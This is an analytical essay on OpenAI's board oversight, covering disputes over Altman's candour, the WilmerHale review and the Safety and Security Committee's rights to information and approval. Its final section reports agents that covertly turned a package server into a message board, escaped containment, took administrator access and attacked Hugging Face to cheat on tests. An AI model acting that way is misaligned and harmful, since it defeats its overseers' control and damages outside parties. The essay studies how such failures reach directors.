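It is less clear how much Altman knew and could have disclosed. Hagey faults him for not telling the board that Microsoft had skipped the approval, but Madhyamam reports that OpenAI's leadership didn't know of the deployment at the time. If OpenAI had advised against the test, somebody there knew at least of the plan, but Altman may still not have known, when he met the directors, that Microsoft had gone ahead. If he knew, he kept a clear breach of the review procedure from the board. Otherwise, the procedure had no reliable way of alerting even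 the chief executive, and the directors had even less chance of finding out.

The breach also exposes a weakness in the DSB's design. Microsoft was one of the two companies reviewing the model, and it also wanted to put the model into its product. When Microsoft didn't wait for approval, OpenAI's directors were the obvious people to object, since they governed the model's owner and had no product to launch that month. But they couldn't object because they didn't know about the breach.

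### Murati and the exemption from review

Mira Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer during all these episodes. On 6 May 2026, jurors at the trial watched a video of her sworn deposition. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that she testified that Altman had once told her, incorrectly, that the company's legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the internal safety board.

Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, an updated version of GPT-4, without any safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Molo was probably referring to the same episode as Murati, but a lawyer's contention is not evidence. According to Futurism, Murati testified under oath to a false statement about a legal exemption, which is a narrower claim than that OpenAI skipped the review.

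Murati said that Altman told different people opposite things, undermined her and was sometimes deceptive. She now runs a competing company, Thinking Machines Lab, but her evidence is hard to dismiss as a grudge because she also testified that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive.

Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers used testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility during cross-examination. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that OpenAI's general answer to the lawsuit was that Musk mainly wanted to undermine a competitor. He may well have wanted that, but his motives don't affect whether the legal team had approved an exemption.

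Altman made this statement to another executive, not to the board, so on this occasion he didn't mislead the directors directly, but the episode still matters for what they could have known. When the DSB reviewed a model, it left a file that a director could ask for. If a model skipped the review because of an oral remark about the lawyers, a director would have to notice that the file was missing.

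### The removal of Altman

The directors' distrust grew slowly. Sutskever testified that he had thought about his concerns for about a year before the board acted. McCauley had joined in 2018, "cautiously optimistic" that the nonprofit structure could resist pressure from investors. According to The Mendocino Voice, she explained in her deposition that the structure needed the company's leadership to keep the board informed. She spoke of "buckets of concerns" about Altman, including lies and resistance to oversight, and said, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us."

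Directors were also surprised to learn, on a matter unrelated to safety, that Altman personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a $175 million investment fund. Not having known this was unwelcome to the outside directors, whose job included watching for conflicts of interest. OpenAI later said that this had been the quickest way to set up the fund and that Altman had no financial interest in it. He gave up ownership in 2024.

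During 2023 Murati, Toner and Sutskever began documenting Altman's conduct, and Sutskever put his examples into a memo for the outside directors. On 17 November four of the six directors (Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo) removed Altman as chief executive and took him and Brockman off the board. In public they said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them (quoted in Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026).

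The directors gave Altman no warning. Toner said he would have done everything in his power to undermine the board before it could vote. The directors were also reluctant to tell the staff why they had removed him. At one meeting, Murati, whom they had just made interim chief executive, and other executives said the executive team would quit unless the board explained itself or resigned within 30 minutes. Nearly all the employees, including Murati and Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave. On 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

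Murati had raised her own doubts about Altman with directors, yet she testified that she pressed them for a fuller justification and feared that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". The directors had gathered their evidence privately from people who expected discretion. This protected their sources, but it left staff and investors, whose support the directors needed, with only a brief reference to candour as an explanation.

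### The WilmerHale review

The new board had three voting members, Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, and Microsoft received a non-voting observer's seat, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle*. Taylor and Summers formed a special committee to examine what had happened. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Picks WilmerHale Lawyers for Altman Firing Investigation* (2023) reported that they interviewed several law firms before choosing Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin of WilmerHale. The committee hired the firm on 8 December 2023.

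The review ended in March 2024, and OpenAI published a summary of a few paragraphs. The lawyers had read more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews, including with members of the former board. They found that the board had dismissed Altman because of a "breakdown in trust" between them, not because of concerns about product safety, security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances.

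The lawyers concluded that the board's public statement had accurately described its decision and reasons, chiefly that Altman had not been candid, and that the board had acted within its discretion. But they also found that the board had moved on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond to its concerns, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

Fortune (2024) noted at the time that OpenAI had not explained what caused the loss of trust. The summary does not mention the three GPT-4 changes, the test in India or the alleged exemption. OpenAI said the lawyers evaluated issues that had come to the former board's attention and others they identified themselves, but it did not list the issues. The phrase "did not mandate removal" is weak evidence that the lawyers found no outright lies to the board. A board can dismiss a chief executive for almost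 any reason and rarely has to, so lawyers could use the phrase even about quite serious misconduct.

The review probably never produced a written report. Tech Brew states that it didn't, in an article on the *New Yorker* investigation. OpenAI's announcement is consistent with this, since it mentions findings, a summary, and several briefings that WilmerHale gave the special committee, but no report. There was also no report among the materials that Musk asked the court to exclude before the trial, which were board resolutions, the press release, emails about media coverage and a social media post by Murati. That is only weak evidence, since OpenAI might have withheld a report as privileged.

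The committee may have had a sound legal reason to keep the findings oral. An opponent in a lawsuit could obtain a written report, and OpenAI had reason to expect lawsuits. The *Kalisman* exception for special committees may also have let the committee keep the lawyers' advice from other directors for a time. But a director who joins later has no report to request and must rely on what colleagues remember.

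Taylor and Summers are the only directors known to have received the briefings. When they recommended that the board stand by its decision to rehire Altman, the only other voting director was D'Angelo, who had voted to remove him. On the day it announced the result, OpenAI also announced three new directors and Altman's return to the board. It did not say whether the new directors had heard the lawyers' findings in any detail. Summers resigned in November 2025 after his correspondence with Jeffrey Epstein was published (Fortune, 2025), leaving Taylor as the only one of the two still on the board.

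In *The Economist*, Taylor and Summers wrote that the review had rejected the idea that any AI safety concern required Altman's replacement. They added that they had found him "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact. Toner has blamed the dismissal on Altman's dishonesty, some of it about safety procedures, and denied that alarm about a new technical advance drove it, so the review's finding on safety doesn't address her complaint. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of OpenAI, objected that safety and candour are obviously connected, because a chief executive whom directors can't trust may mislead them about safety too. The praise for Altman's openness describes his dealings with the new board, which he had every reason to impress, so it is weak evidence of what he had told the old one.

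The jury in *Musk v. Altman* did not get to consider the review. Musk objected that OpenAI had disclosed privileged material selectively, and Judge Gonzalez Rogers barred OpenAI's witnesses from testifying that a prominent law firm had carried out an independent investigation. They could say only that the company had consulted lawyers. She wanted to avoid a trial within the trial over the investigation's quality. The most thorough inquiry into what Altman told his directors has therefore had no outside test, and only a small group can check its conclusions against the evidence.

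### Concealment or a missing reporting system

The former directors say that management withheld information from them. Another possible explanation is that they had never built a system for getting it. Delaware's duty of oversight makes directors responsible for setting up such a system, whether or not the chief executive is honest.

The ChatGPT launch fits a missing reporting system better than deliberate concealment. There is no sign of a rule requiring Altman to tell the board about releases, and the staff expected little from the product. Altman also emailed the directors about another planned model that October, which someone trying to hide releases would not have done. The board seems to have been in roughly the same position as Boeing's before the first 737 MAX crash, receiving safety news when management chose to send it.

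An account by Nathan Labenz, an outside tester of GPT-4, also suggests that directors saw little of the evidence on safety. Labenz has said on his podcast that an early version of the model would readily help plan a terrorist attack. He found that the version OpenAI called safer behaved almost the same way, so he approached a board member and urged the directors to try the model. His account is unsworn, and he has since come to view OpenAI's conduct more favorably. Still, if a volunteer tester had to suggest this, the directors were probably not getting regular demonstrations or test results.

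The GPT-4 changes are the best evidence for deliberate withholding. If Hagey's account is accurate, the subject came before the board and Altman gave the directors a wrong answer. Regular reports from the chief executive wouldn't have helped, because Altman would have written them. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid to testify on nonprofit governance, said a board can't accept a chief executive who releases a model without review and misstates the need for one, even if the model turns out to be safe. Schizer was assuming that Musk's lawyers would prove their version of the facts, and he didn't claim to know whether it was true.

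The record partly supports both explanations. Toner and her colleagues did more than Boeing's directors. One of them checked a claim against the evidence, and they eventually dismissed an executive they no longer believed. But some of them had doubted Altman for months, which was good reason to arrange a source of information he didn't control. They could have asked for copies of the DSB's decisions or for regular meetings with safety staff without Altman present. No public account describes such an arrangement, though the directors may have tried and failed to get one.

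OpenAI filled some of these gaps after the removal. Under the December 2023 framework, directors would receive the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, which would draw on a monthly report from the preparedness team, according to The Edge Singapore. The company announced an anonymous whistleblower hotline and additional board committees in March 2024, along with the result of the review, and formed the Safety and Security Committee that May.

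If OpenAI had been required to tell the board about every release, the directors would have known about ChatGPT, and perhaps about the test in India if the requirement had also covered Microsoft's tests. If they had received copies of the DSB's decisions directly, they would have seen that two of the three GPT-4 changes had no approval. Neither measure would have caught a false claim that the lawyers had exempted a model, because the DSB would have had no decision to send. The directors would have needed a rule that every exemption be in writing and signed by the lawyer who granted it, or an employee willing to come to them.

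## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee: its rights to information and approval

OpenAI's old board needed a source of safety information that Altman didn't control. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which OpenAI set up in May 2024, at first met that need poorly because Altman was one of its nine members and it could only advise. It had 90 days to evaluate the company's safety processes before presenting its findings to the board, according to SD Times' *OpenAI announces changes to its safety and security practices*. The committee no longer includes executives, has gained the right to approve releases, and now belongs to a different corporation from the one that builds the models. Its power to stop a release is strong on paper, but its rights to information are harder to establish because OpenAI has not published most of the documents that define them.

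### Independence in September 2024

OpenAI announced the committee after disbanding its Superalignment team, which had worked on controlling the most serious dangers from AI. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned. After the 90 days, the committee recommended tighter security, more openness about safety work, more outside testing and a single framework for model launches. It also recommended independent governance, and in September OpenAI reduced the committee to four outside directors. Under the new arrangement, the committee shared its power to delay releases with the full board, according to Quartz's *OpenAI's new safety committee has some suggestions*.

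By then, the committee had already reviewed o1-preview, an early "reasoning" model, examining both the safety criteria and the test results before OpenAI launched it. A committee that sees only the results has to accept management's definition of a pass. It isn't clear whether the SSC still examines the criteria for every major model, though SD Times reported that it would continue to review releases during and after development.

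A written consent dated 15 September 2024 gave the committee its powers. A written consent is a resolution that every director signs instead of voting at a meeting. This one is unpublished, and the little that outsiders know of its wording comes from a later agreement that quotes it.

### What the full boards receive

The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), the staff group that advises the chief executive before leadership briefs the SSC, has a less secure role than it had in 2025. Not For Private Gain points out that under the Preparedness Framework the SAG determined which threats to plan for, whether a model had crossed a capability threshold and whether the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI left these responsibilities out of the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, though both policies were in force that September. If the SAG's judgements lose influence, the SSC's briefing will depend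 more on the executives who give it.

The Preparedness Framework also predates the restructuring and describes OpenAI as having a single board. Under the framework, "the board" may reverse a release decision, but there have been two boards since October 2025, so it is unclear which one has this power. The SSC is a committee of the Foundation's board, while the executives who decide on releases answer to the company's board.

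The 2025 agreements with the attorneys general also do not specify what the committee tells the other directors. They provide for information to go from the company's board to the SSC's chair, but contain no matching clause for information going the other way.

### Why the committee needed a contract

Until October 2025, the nonprofit's board governed all of OpenAI, so a committee of that board could give the company orders. The restructuring gave the company its own board, but the Safety and Security Committee stayed with the nonprofit and so needed a new basis for its authority over the company.

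OpenAI originally planned to end the nonprofit's control. Under its December 2024 proposal, the nonprofit would have hired staff for charitable work in health care, education and science, with no role in AI safety, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities there, negotiated for about a year and obtained 20 concessions in return for not opposing the deal. Most of the details are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed on 27 October. Delaware issued a Statement of No Objection the next day with nearly the same terms. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) calls the SSC a "critical decision maker" on safety for all of OpenAI.

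### The power to stop a release

Paragraph 8 of the California memorandum requires the company's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. The rule also covers everything the SSC's members do in that role. OpenAI wrote it into the company's certificate of incorporation, which is public.

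The mission-only rule therefore applies automatically to any question that reaches the SSC, but whether it applies to other questions depends on how someone at the company classifies them. If an engineering manager treats a change to a test environment as routine, the committee may never hear of it, and nobody will ask whether the rule applied. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI hasn't explained publicly what it counts as a safety and security matter.

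The Foundation has a financial interest in fast releases. It received shares then worth about $130 billion, or 26 percent of the company, and a warrant for more if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that the warrant might bias the SSC's deployment decisions. Strictly, paragraph 8 excludes this interest because the Foundation is a stockholder. But a director could sincerely believe that a richer Foundation does more good and that a profitable launch therefore serves the mission, and others would find it hard to show that money had influenced the decision.

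Paragraph 9 gives the SSC authority it would otherwise lack by requiring the company and the Foundation to sign a contract. The contract must give the committee "an effective approval right, consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization", over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI has to send the contract and any material amendment to the California attorney general, but it hasn't published the contract. The memorandum defines the new right by reference to earlier practice, which was authorized by the written consent of September 2024, also unpublished.

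The contract might work in either of two ways, which would greatly affect what the committee learns. If the company needs the committee's consent to release a model, management has to bring it every covered release, and a briefing with too little detail only delays the launch. If the company can release a model unless the committee objects, management could launch one it considers minor without the committee ever knowing. "Approval right" suggests that the company needs consent, but "effective" leaves some doubt because lawyers also use it for an arrangement that achieves a result without formally providing for it.

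Under paragraph 11, the SSC can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee therefore doesn't have to show that a model has reached a defined level of danger, and executives can't defeat an objection by citing a test score.

The committee's power to halt training or internal testing is less certain. The written consent covers "model development and deployment", and a requirement to stop a dangerous experiment would seem to be a safeguard in the ordinary sense. But the memorandum's only example of something the SSC can halt is a release. Whether the committee can also halt earlier work may matter as much as its power over launches, because OpenAI's models can do damage before anyone outside the company uses them.

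If the company ignored the committee, the Foundation could in principle enforce the contract, but nine of its eleven directors would be deciding whether to sue a company they also direct. California's attorney general is a more credible enforcer. Disputes under the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. The Foundation must also tell the attorney general in advance about any material change to the SSC's authority.

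### Rights to documents, meetings and people

Paragraph 10 gives Kolter unusually good access for someone who isn't a director of the company. As the SSC's chair, he must be a director of the Foundation and cannot be a director of the company. He may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he gets everything the company regularly shares with its directors, plus any additional information they receive on AI safety and security. Unlike many observers' contracts, the memorandum has no exception for privileged discussions.

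The weakness of paragraph 10 is that it entitles Kolter only to information the company's directors receive. If management doesn't tell them about an incident, he has to rely on the SSC's own briefings. The memorandum also gives these rights only to the chair, although most of the other members don't need them because they sit on the company's board.

Because of the separation, Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, has a director's right to inspect records only at the Foundation. David Vélez, a director of the company and one of its customers, therefore has a stronger statutory claim to the company's test files than Kolter, who depends on agreements that are mostly not public.

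Paragraph 13 could make up for this. It requires the company to give the Foundation, without charge, the resources and personnel it reasonably needs for its mission, including advanced research, AI models, internal tools and employees. If the two can't agree on what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The company can't end the arrangement without the Foundation's written consent. The details belong in a Support and Services Agreement, which OpenAI hasn't published either.

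Under this clause, the SSC could have a safety engineer explain an odd test result without a vice president present. It could also run its own tests on an unreleased model, or borrow three researchers for a month to check a Safeguards Report. Of the published terms, paragraph 13 comes closest to giving the committee direct access to the testers. But the right belongs to the Foundation, so the SSC probably has to go through the Foundation's board if the company refuses. Access to research and intellectual property must also preserve the value of that material, which gives the company a defensible reason to restrict what is sensitive.

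None of these clauses contains a reporting trigger like the one-day rule for Boeing's safety committee. The memorandum sets no deadline for telling the SSC about an escaped model, a failed safeguard or a dispute among the staff. OpenAI may have agreed to a deadline in the approval contract or set one internally.

The table shows what each person or group can obtain under the published terms and Delaware law. It assumes that the three other members who were on the SSC in September 2024 still serve.

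| Who | Meetings and papers of the company's board | Other safety information |
|---|---|---|
| SSC chair: Kolter | Attends all meetings, including committees; receives regular papers and any additional safety papers | SSC briefings; can ask leadership for more |
| SSC member on the Foundation's board only: Christiano | Attends the board as a non-voting observer; rights to papers unpublished | SSC briefings; can ask with the committee |
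| SSC members on both boards: D'Angelo, Nakasone, Seligman | Receive them as directors | SSC briefings; can also demand the company's records as directors |
| Outside directors who aren't on the SSC: Taylor, Desmond-Hellmann, Ogunlesi, Vélez, Vince | Receive them as directors | No published right to SSC briefings; can demand the records of either body |
| Chief executive: Altman | Receives them as a director | Gets the SAG's recommendations and can see most of the evidence before the SSC does |
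| California attorney general | No regular access | Regular meetings, a copy of the approval contract, notice of changes to the SSC's authority |
| The public | None | Published test results and the company's annual report on its mission |

Every director outside the SSC sits on both boards and so has a legal means of obtaining the committee's papers and the company's. But no published rule entitles these directors to receive the committee's papers without asking.

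### Two formal delays

The main evidence that the committee has used its powers is Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026. He said "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee's many requests for more data had also delayed models, and that nobody had pushed back when the committee exercised its authority. Not For Private Gain, usually a critic of OpenAI, quotes the transcript and calls the testimony encouraging.

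Kolter was under oath and describing events he had taken part in, but his account also helped OpenAI, which was defending itself against the charge that it had abandoned its charitable purpose. The published excerpts don't identify the models or give the reasons for the delays, their length or any changes OpenAI made to the safeguards. Two requests in about two years, with no pushback, could mean either that OpenAI usually brought the committee well-prepared releases or that the committee rarely challenged them.

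The committee's requests for more data delayed releases, though Kolter didn't describe a vote or a formal objection in these cases. One would expect such delays if OpenAI needs the committee's consent before a major launch. An approval right lets the committee hold a release until executives answer its request, whereas with only a right to information, they could release the model before providing the data.

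This leverage helps only with questions the committee thinks to ask, and it is strongest when a release is waiting. During a training run or internal testing, there may be no launch to delay, so management has less reason to answer quickly.

### Overlapping boards

In September 2026 Not For Private Gain warned that the Foundation might not be exercising the independent oversight that the attorneys general had tried to secure. It pointed to the overlap between the two boards and to the commercial ties that six of the Foundation's ten directors at the time had to OpenAI or its market. Only one of the SSC's four known members, D'Angelo, was among those six. He was included because Quora's chatbot platform, Poe, is a large OpenAI customer. The committee therefore looks more independent than the board that appoints it.

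The Foundation controls the company mainly through its power to appoint and remove the company's directors. *Not For Private Gain* pointed out in 2025 that this power is worth very little if those directors also run the Foundation and are loyal primarily to the company. The memorandum requires directors with both roles to take yearly training on keeping the two loyalties apart. Outside lawyers and the company's own chief compliance officer provide the training.

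One advantage of the overlap, which its critics tend to overlook, is that directors who sit on both boards routinely see the company's board papers and can demand its records. A wholly separate Foundation board would be freer to object but would know less, unless it negotiated broad rights to information. Kolter's position under paragraph 10 is an attempt to combine that freedom with access to information, and it would make sense to extend the same rights to every Foundation director who doesn't sit on the company's board.

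OpenAI's other stockholders can remove up to a third of the company's board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote, but they can't remove anyone from the Foundation's board. An SSC member who angered investors could therefore lose their seat on the company's board and remain on the committee.

### Staff

The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, almost five months after the restructuring. The known hires worked on grants and general operations, which is partly why Not For Private Gain doubted that the SSC had any staff of its own. The Foundation also had no chief executive, though it oversees a company with thousands of employees.

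Under paragraph 13 of the memorandum, the company must supply only what the Foundation reasonably requires. If the Foundation's board never asked for staff for the SSC, the company wouldn't be in breach, and the fault would lie with the Foundation's directors. Another campaign page, *OpenAI Report Card*, therefore overstates the memorandum when it describes proper staffing of the SSC as a requirement.

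At the trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, indicated that the nonprofit had no staff for AI safety research. He said that the company "does AI research and ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". This fairly describes where research happens, and the SSC doesn't need to duplicate the company's laboratories. But the SSC's purpose is to check whether the company has ensured safety, so it needs at least a few people who can read the underlying evidence and who don't report to the executives seeking approval. The company could be lending it such people under the support agreement without announcing it.

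### The missing documents

Outsiders would learn most from three documents: the written consent of September 2024, the approval contract and the support agreement. The consent would show what the directors delegated and perhaps what the SSC must report back to them. Not For Private Gain asked for this document in November 2025. The approval contract would show whether the company must wait for the SSC's approval, which releases need it and whether the right extends to training. The support agreement would show what the SSC may ask for and how quickly the company must respond.

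OpenAI has sound reasons to keep some of the committee's work secret, such as the details of a dangerous capability or a security weakness, but those reasons don't obviously apply to a list of the committee's powers. OpenAI has already let the attorney general quote part of the consent in a public memorandum, and it could redact anything sensitive from the rest. Not For Private Gain also wanted confirmation that the SSC's contractual rights would survive if OpenAI sold shares to the public, which its finance chief expected in 2027 or sooner.

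### Paul Christiano joins

On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, trying to make AI systems pursue what people want. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and worked on testing advanced models for the US government. He kept a government post as a senior adviser, in which he recuses himself from all matters involving OpenAI and all model evaluations.

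Christiano is a non-voting observer on the company's board. The Foundation didn't say in its announcement which papers he receives. Kolter's right to documents comes from his position as chair, so Christiano's may be narrower. If the company let him attend board meetings but didn't give him the safety papers, he would have to rely on Kolter or the committee's briefings to learn what they contain.

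Christiano's appointment gives the SSC a second machine learning specialist, one who is openly worried about losing control of AI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three. He said the numbers expressed his beliefs and did not come from a precise model. He didn't think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and he wrote that joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

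He was encouraged that the other SSC members, the board and the company's leaders took the problem seriously, but he wanted the world to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, his presence on the committee isn't much evidence, since outsiders can't see what he reads or how he votes.

Taylor said that Christiano's experience and technical judgement would strengthen the board's oversight and the SSC's work. The Foundation added that its governance was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". The appointment partly answers the complaint about expertise and independence, though one more part-time director doesn't replace a staff.

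Christiano's arrival also seems to have let the Foundation meet a requirement seven weeks before the deadline. Paragraph 14 gave the Foundation until 28 October 2026, one year after the restructuring, to have another director besides the SSC's chair who served only on its own board. The two directors it added in July, Vélez and Robin Vince, also joined the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that Christiano's arrival met the requirement but calls it the bare minimum, with nine of eleven directors still on both boards.

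California's clause leaves a small legal doubt because it refers to a "current" director of the Foundation, which could mean someone already on the board in October 2025. Under that reading, one of the directors on both boards would have had to leave the company's board. The clause more likely means anyone serving at the deadline. The Delaware Department of Justice describes the commitment simply as requiring at least two Foundation directors, including the SSC's chair, who don't serve on the company's board. The OpenAI Foundation presented the appointment as building on the 2025 commitments but didn't claim that it fulfilled this one.

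In that announcement, the Foundation named only two SSC members, Kolter and Christiano. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman were all still Foundation directors in September 2026, and if all three are still on the committee, it has five members.

### The annual report and the attorneys general

Paragraph 17 requires the company to publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. None had appeared by September 2026, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have published one by mid-November. The memorandum gives no exact date for the first report, although a year had passed by the end of October. The company writes the report itself and doesn't have to mention the SSC. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose in the report when the committee had delayed releases or required safeguards, what staff and money the committee had, and how it had learned of safety incidents. If OpenAI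 answered these questions, the public would learn more about the SSC than from anything since Kolter's testimony.

The attorneys general can also get information privately. Under paragraph 18, members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet California's officials twice a year, and senior people from the company must be available every quarter. OpenAI must also provide timely information about its operations. The paragraph doesn't mention the SSC, so although the two committees may share members, the attorneys general have no guaranteed meeting with the people who review the evidence on a dangerous model. Nor does the memorandum entitle them to the SSC's papers.

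On 16 November 2026, California sued both the OpenAI Foundation and the company over that summer's cyberattack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. According to the complaint, the company answered the state's subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

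OpenAI disputes that it hides information. Its spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and had engaged "constructively" with the attorney general's office (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations. If the case reaches discovery, the state could ask the Foundation for the SSC's minutes and briefings, which OpenAI's stockholders would struggle to obtain.

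## OpenAI in summer 2026: the Hugging Face incident and the releases that followed

The Safety and Security Committee's (SSC) clearest power is over releases, but OpenAI's most serious known safety failure of 2026 came mainly from a research model the company never meant to release. During cybersecurity tests in July, OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own with software tools) used a shared server to exchange messages and escape their isolated test environment. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for ways to cheat on the tests.

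Staff had seen parts of this weeks earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI has since published enough dates to trace how far up the company some of those warnings went.

### Who knew what, and when

OpenAI dates the agents' first message to 12 May in the technical report it published on 26 August. An agent in a training run needed a missing file and left a note asking for it on Artifactory, a server that supplies agents with software packages. Other agents found such notes the next day, and the server became a message board. There is no sign that any employee noticed. There had been earlier hints. Agents first wrote a file to the server on 20 April, and on 8 May one tried and failed to reach the internet through it.

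By 26 May agents had succeeded. Around then, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. This is the first time people at OpenAI are known to have had information a director would have wanted to hear. In its report, OpenAI doesn't identify the team or say whom the team told.

On 26 June, agents in an evaluation called ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit security flaws, gained administrator access to the server. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about scanning on the internal network. Responders traced the activity to the evaluation, whose agents were using the server as "an improvised message board and a network pivot". The on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. Agents kept their administrator access for another week, until their traffic crashed the server late on 4 July.

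The crash led to a fuller investigation. On 5 July responders discovered the administrator-level break-in, opened a security incident and took the server offline. They rebuilt it, blocked the flaw they had found and reported the flaw to the server's developer. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the July response didn't know about the message board or understand why the agents' messages mattered. Yet on-call responders had identified a message board on 27 June, eight days earlier, and another team had seen one in May. Either those observations never reached the leaders, or the on-call responders understood less at the time than OpenAI later reported, which is possible because OpenAI wrote its report with hindsight.

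Agents were back on the internet just after midnight (UTC) on 8 July and built a new message board that afternoon. They attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face did not know who was responsible when it announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken in and that the company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

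OpenAI discovered the connection through a separate alert on 19 July about agents' activity on its own network. On 20 July its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. That day OpenAI told Hugging Face that OpenAI's models were probably involved, and it told the public on 21 July.

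There were 69 days between 12 May and 20 July, but nobody had anything to report for the first two weeks. About 55 days passed after the internal team's observation, and 23 after the advice of 27 June. OpenAI told the victim on the same day it understood what had happened. The delay occurred because people didn't understand the evidence, or didn't share it with colleagues who might have understood it.

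OpenAI trained the research model while the message board and the route to the internet were open. The company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that this training reinforced attempts to probe the surrounding systems, which may have made the model more inclined to do so in July. If the team that saw the message board in May had got the training stopped, that might have removed some of the cause of the incident as well as the opportunity for it.

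### Independent checks on the dates

Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) supports OpenAI's dates for the attack with evidence from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. The earliest run in the data began on the evening of 7 July, about three hours before the time OpenAI gives for renewed internet access.

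They had less evidence for earlier dates. For 26 June, they had one transcript, from the agent that OpenAI believed was the first to gain administrator access. The transcript also shows the agent discovering a message board. They relied partly on what OpenAI told them about the crash, the rebuilding and the restart. They give 6 July for the rebuilt server, as the technical report does, but OpenAI's blog post lists the rebuilding under 8 July.

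OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and the agreed scope excluded its handling of the incident. Wijk and colleagues didn't see OpenAI's technical report before publication. OpenAI is therefore the only source for the message of 12 May, the internal team's observation and the advice of 27 June. The last two embarrass the company, so it had little reason to invent them, but it may have left out other warnings.

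### Three rules for informing directors

The table applies three hypothetical reporting rules to what staff had seen, assuming that they recognised it and reported it. The first would have entitled the SSC to a report at the end of each quarter, the second before each release, and the third within a day of staff seeing a containment failure (agents getting past the limits of their environment).

| Reporting rule | Reports due before the attack began on 11 July | Next report due |
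|---|---|---|
| Every quarter | 30 June | 30 September |
| Before each release | None on the main model, which OpenAI never meant to release | By 3 September, for GPT-6 Astra |
| Within a day of a containment failure | About 27 May, 28 June and 6 July | 20 July |

The quarterly rule benefits from lucky timing here. Its report would have been due three days after the on-call staff's advice and eleven days before the attack. If the agents had started in early July, the directors would have waited almost three months. A quarterly report is also a summary, and could easily have left out two episodes that the staff considered minor.

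A rule requiring a briefing for each release would not have applied to the main model in the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, is available to customers, so its release would have required a briefing. But that briefing would have been about Sol's own test results, and would have mentioned agents escaping during the training of other models only if someone had thought this relevant.

The containment rule would have worked best. A report on 6 July would have reached the SSC a day before the evaluations resumed, when a director could still have asked whether staff had found every route the agents had used. The committee would also have known about the May observation, the June alert and the July break-in together, which the leaders handling the response apparently did not. It is less certain whether the committee could then have ordered staff to keep the evaluations paused.

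Under such a rule, directors would have received more than 80 notices if OpenAI lost control of its agents as often as California alleges. Because they serve part-time, they might soon have started skimming them. OpenAI could instead send directors a monthly list of minor cases and call them the same day about serious ones, but staff would then again decide which cases were serious.

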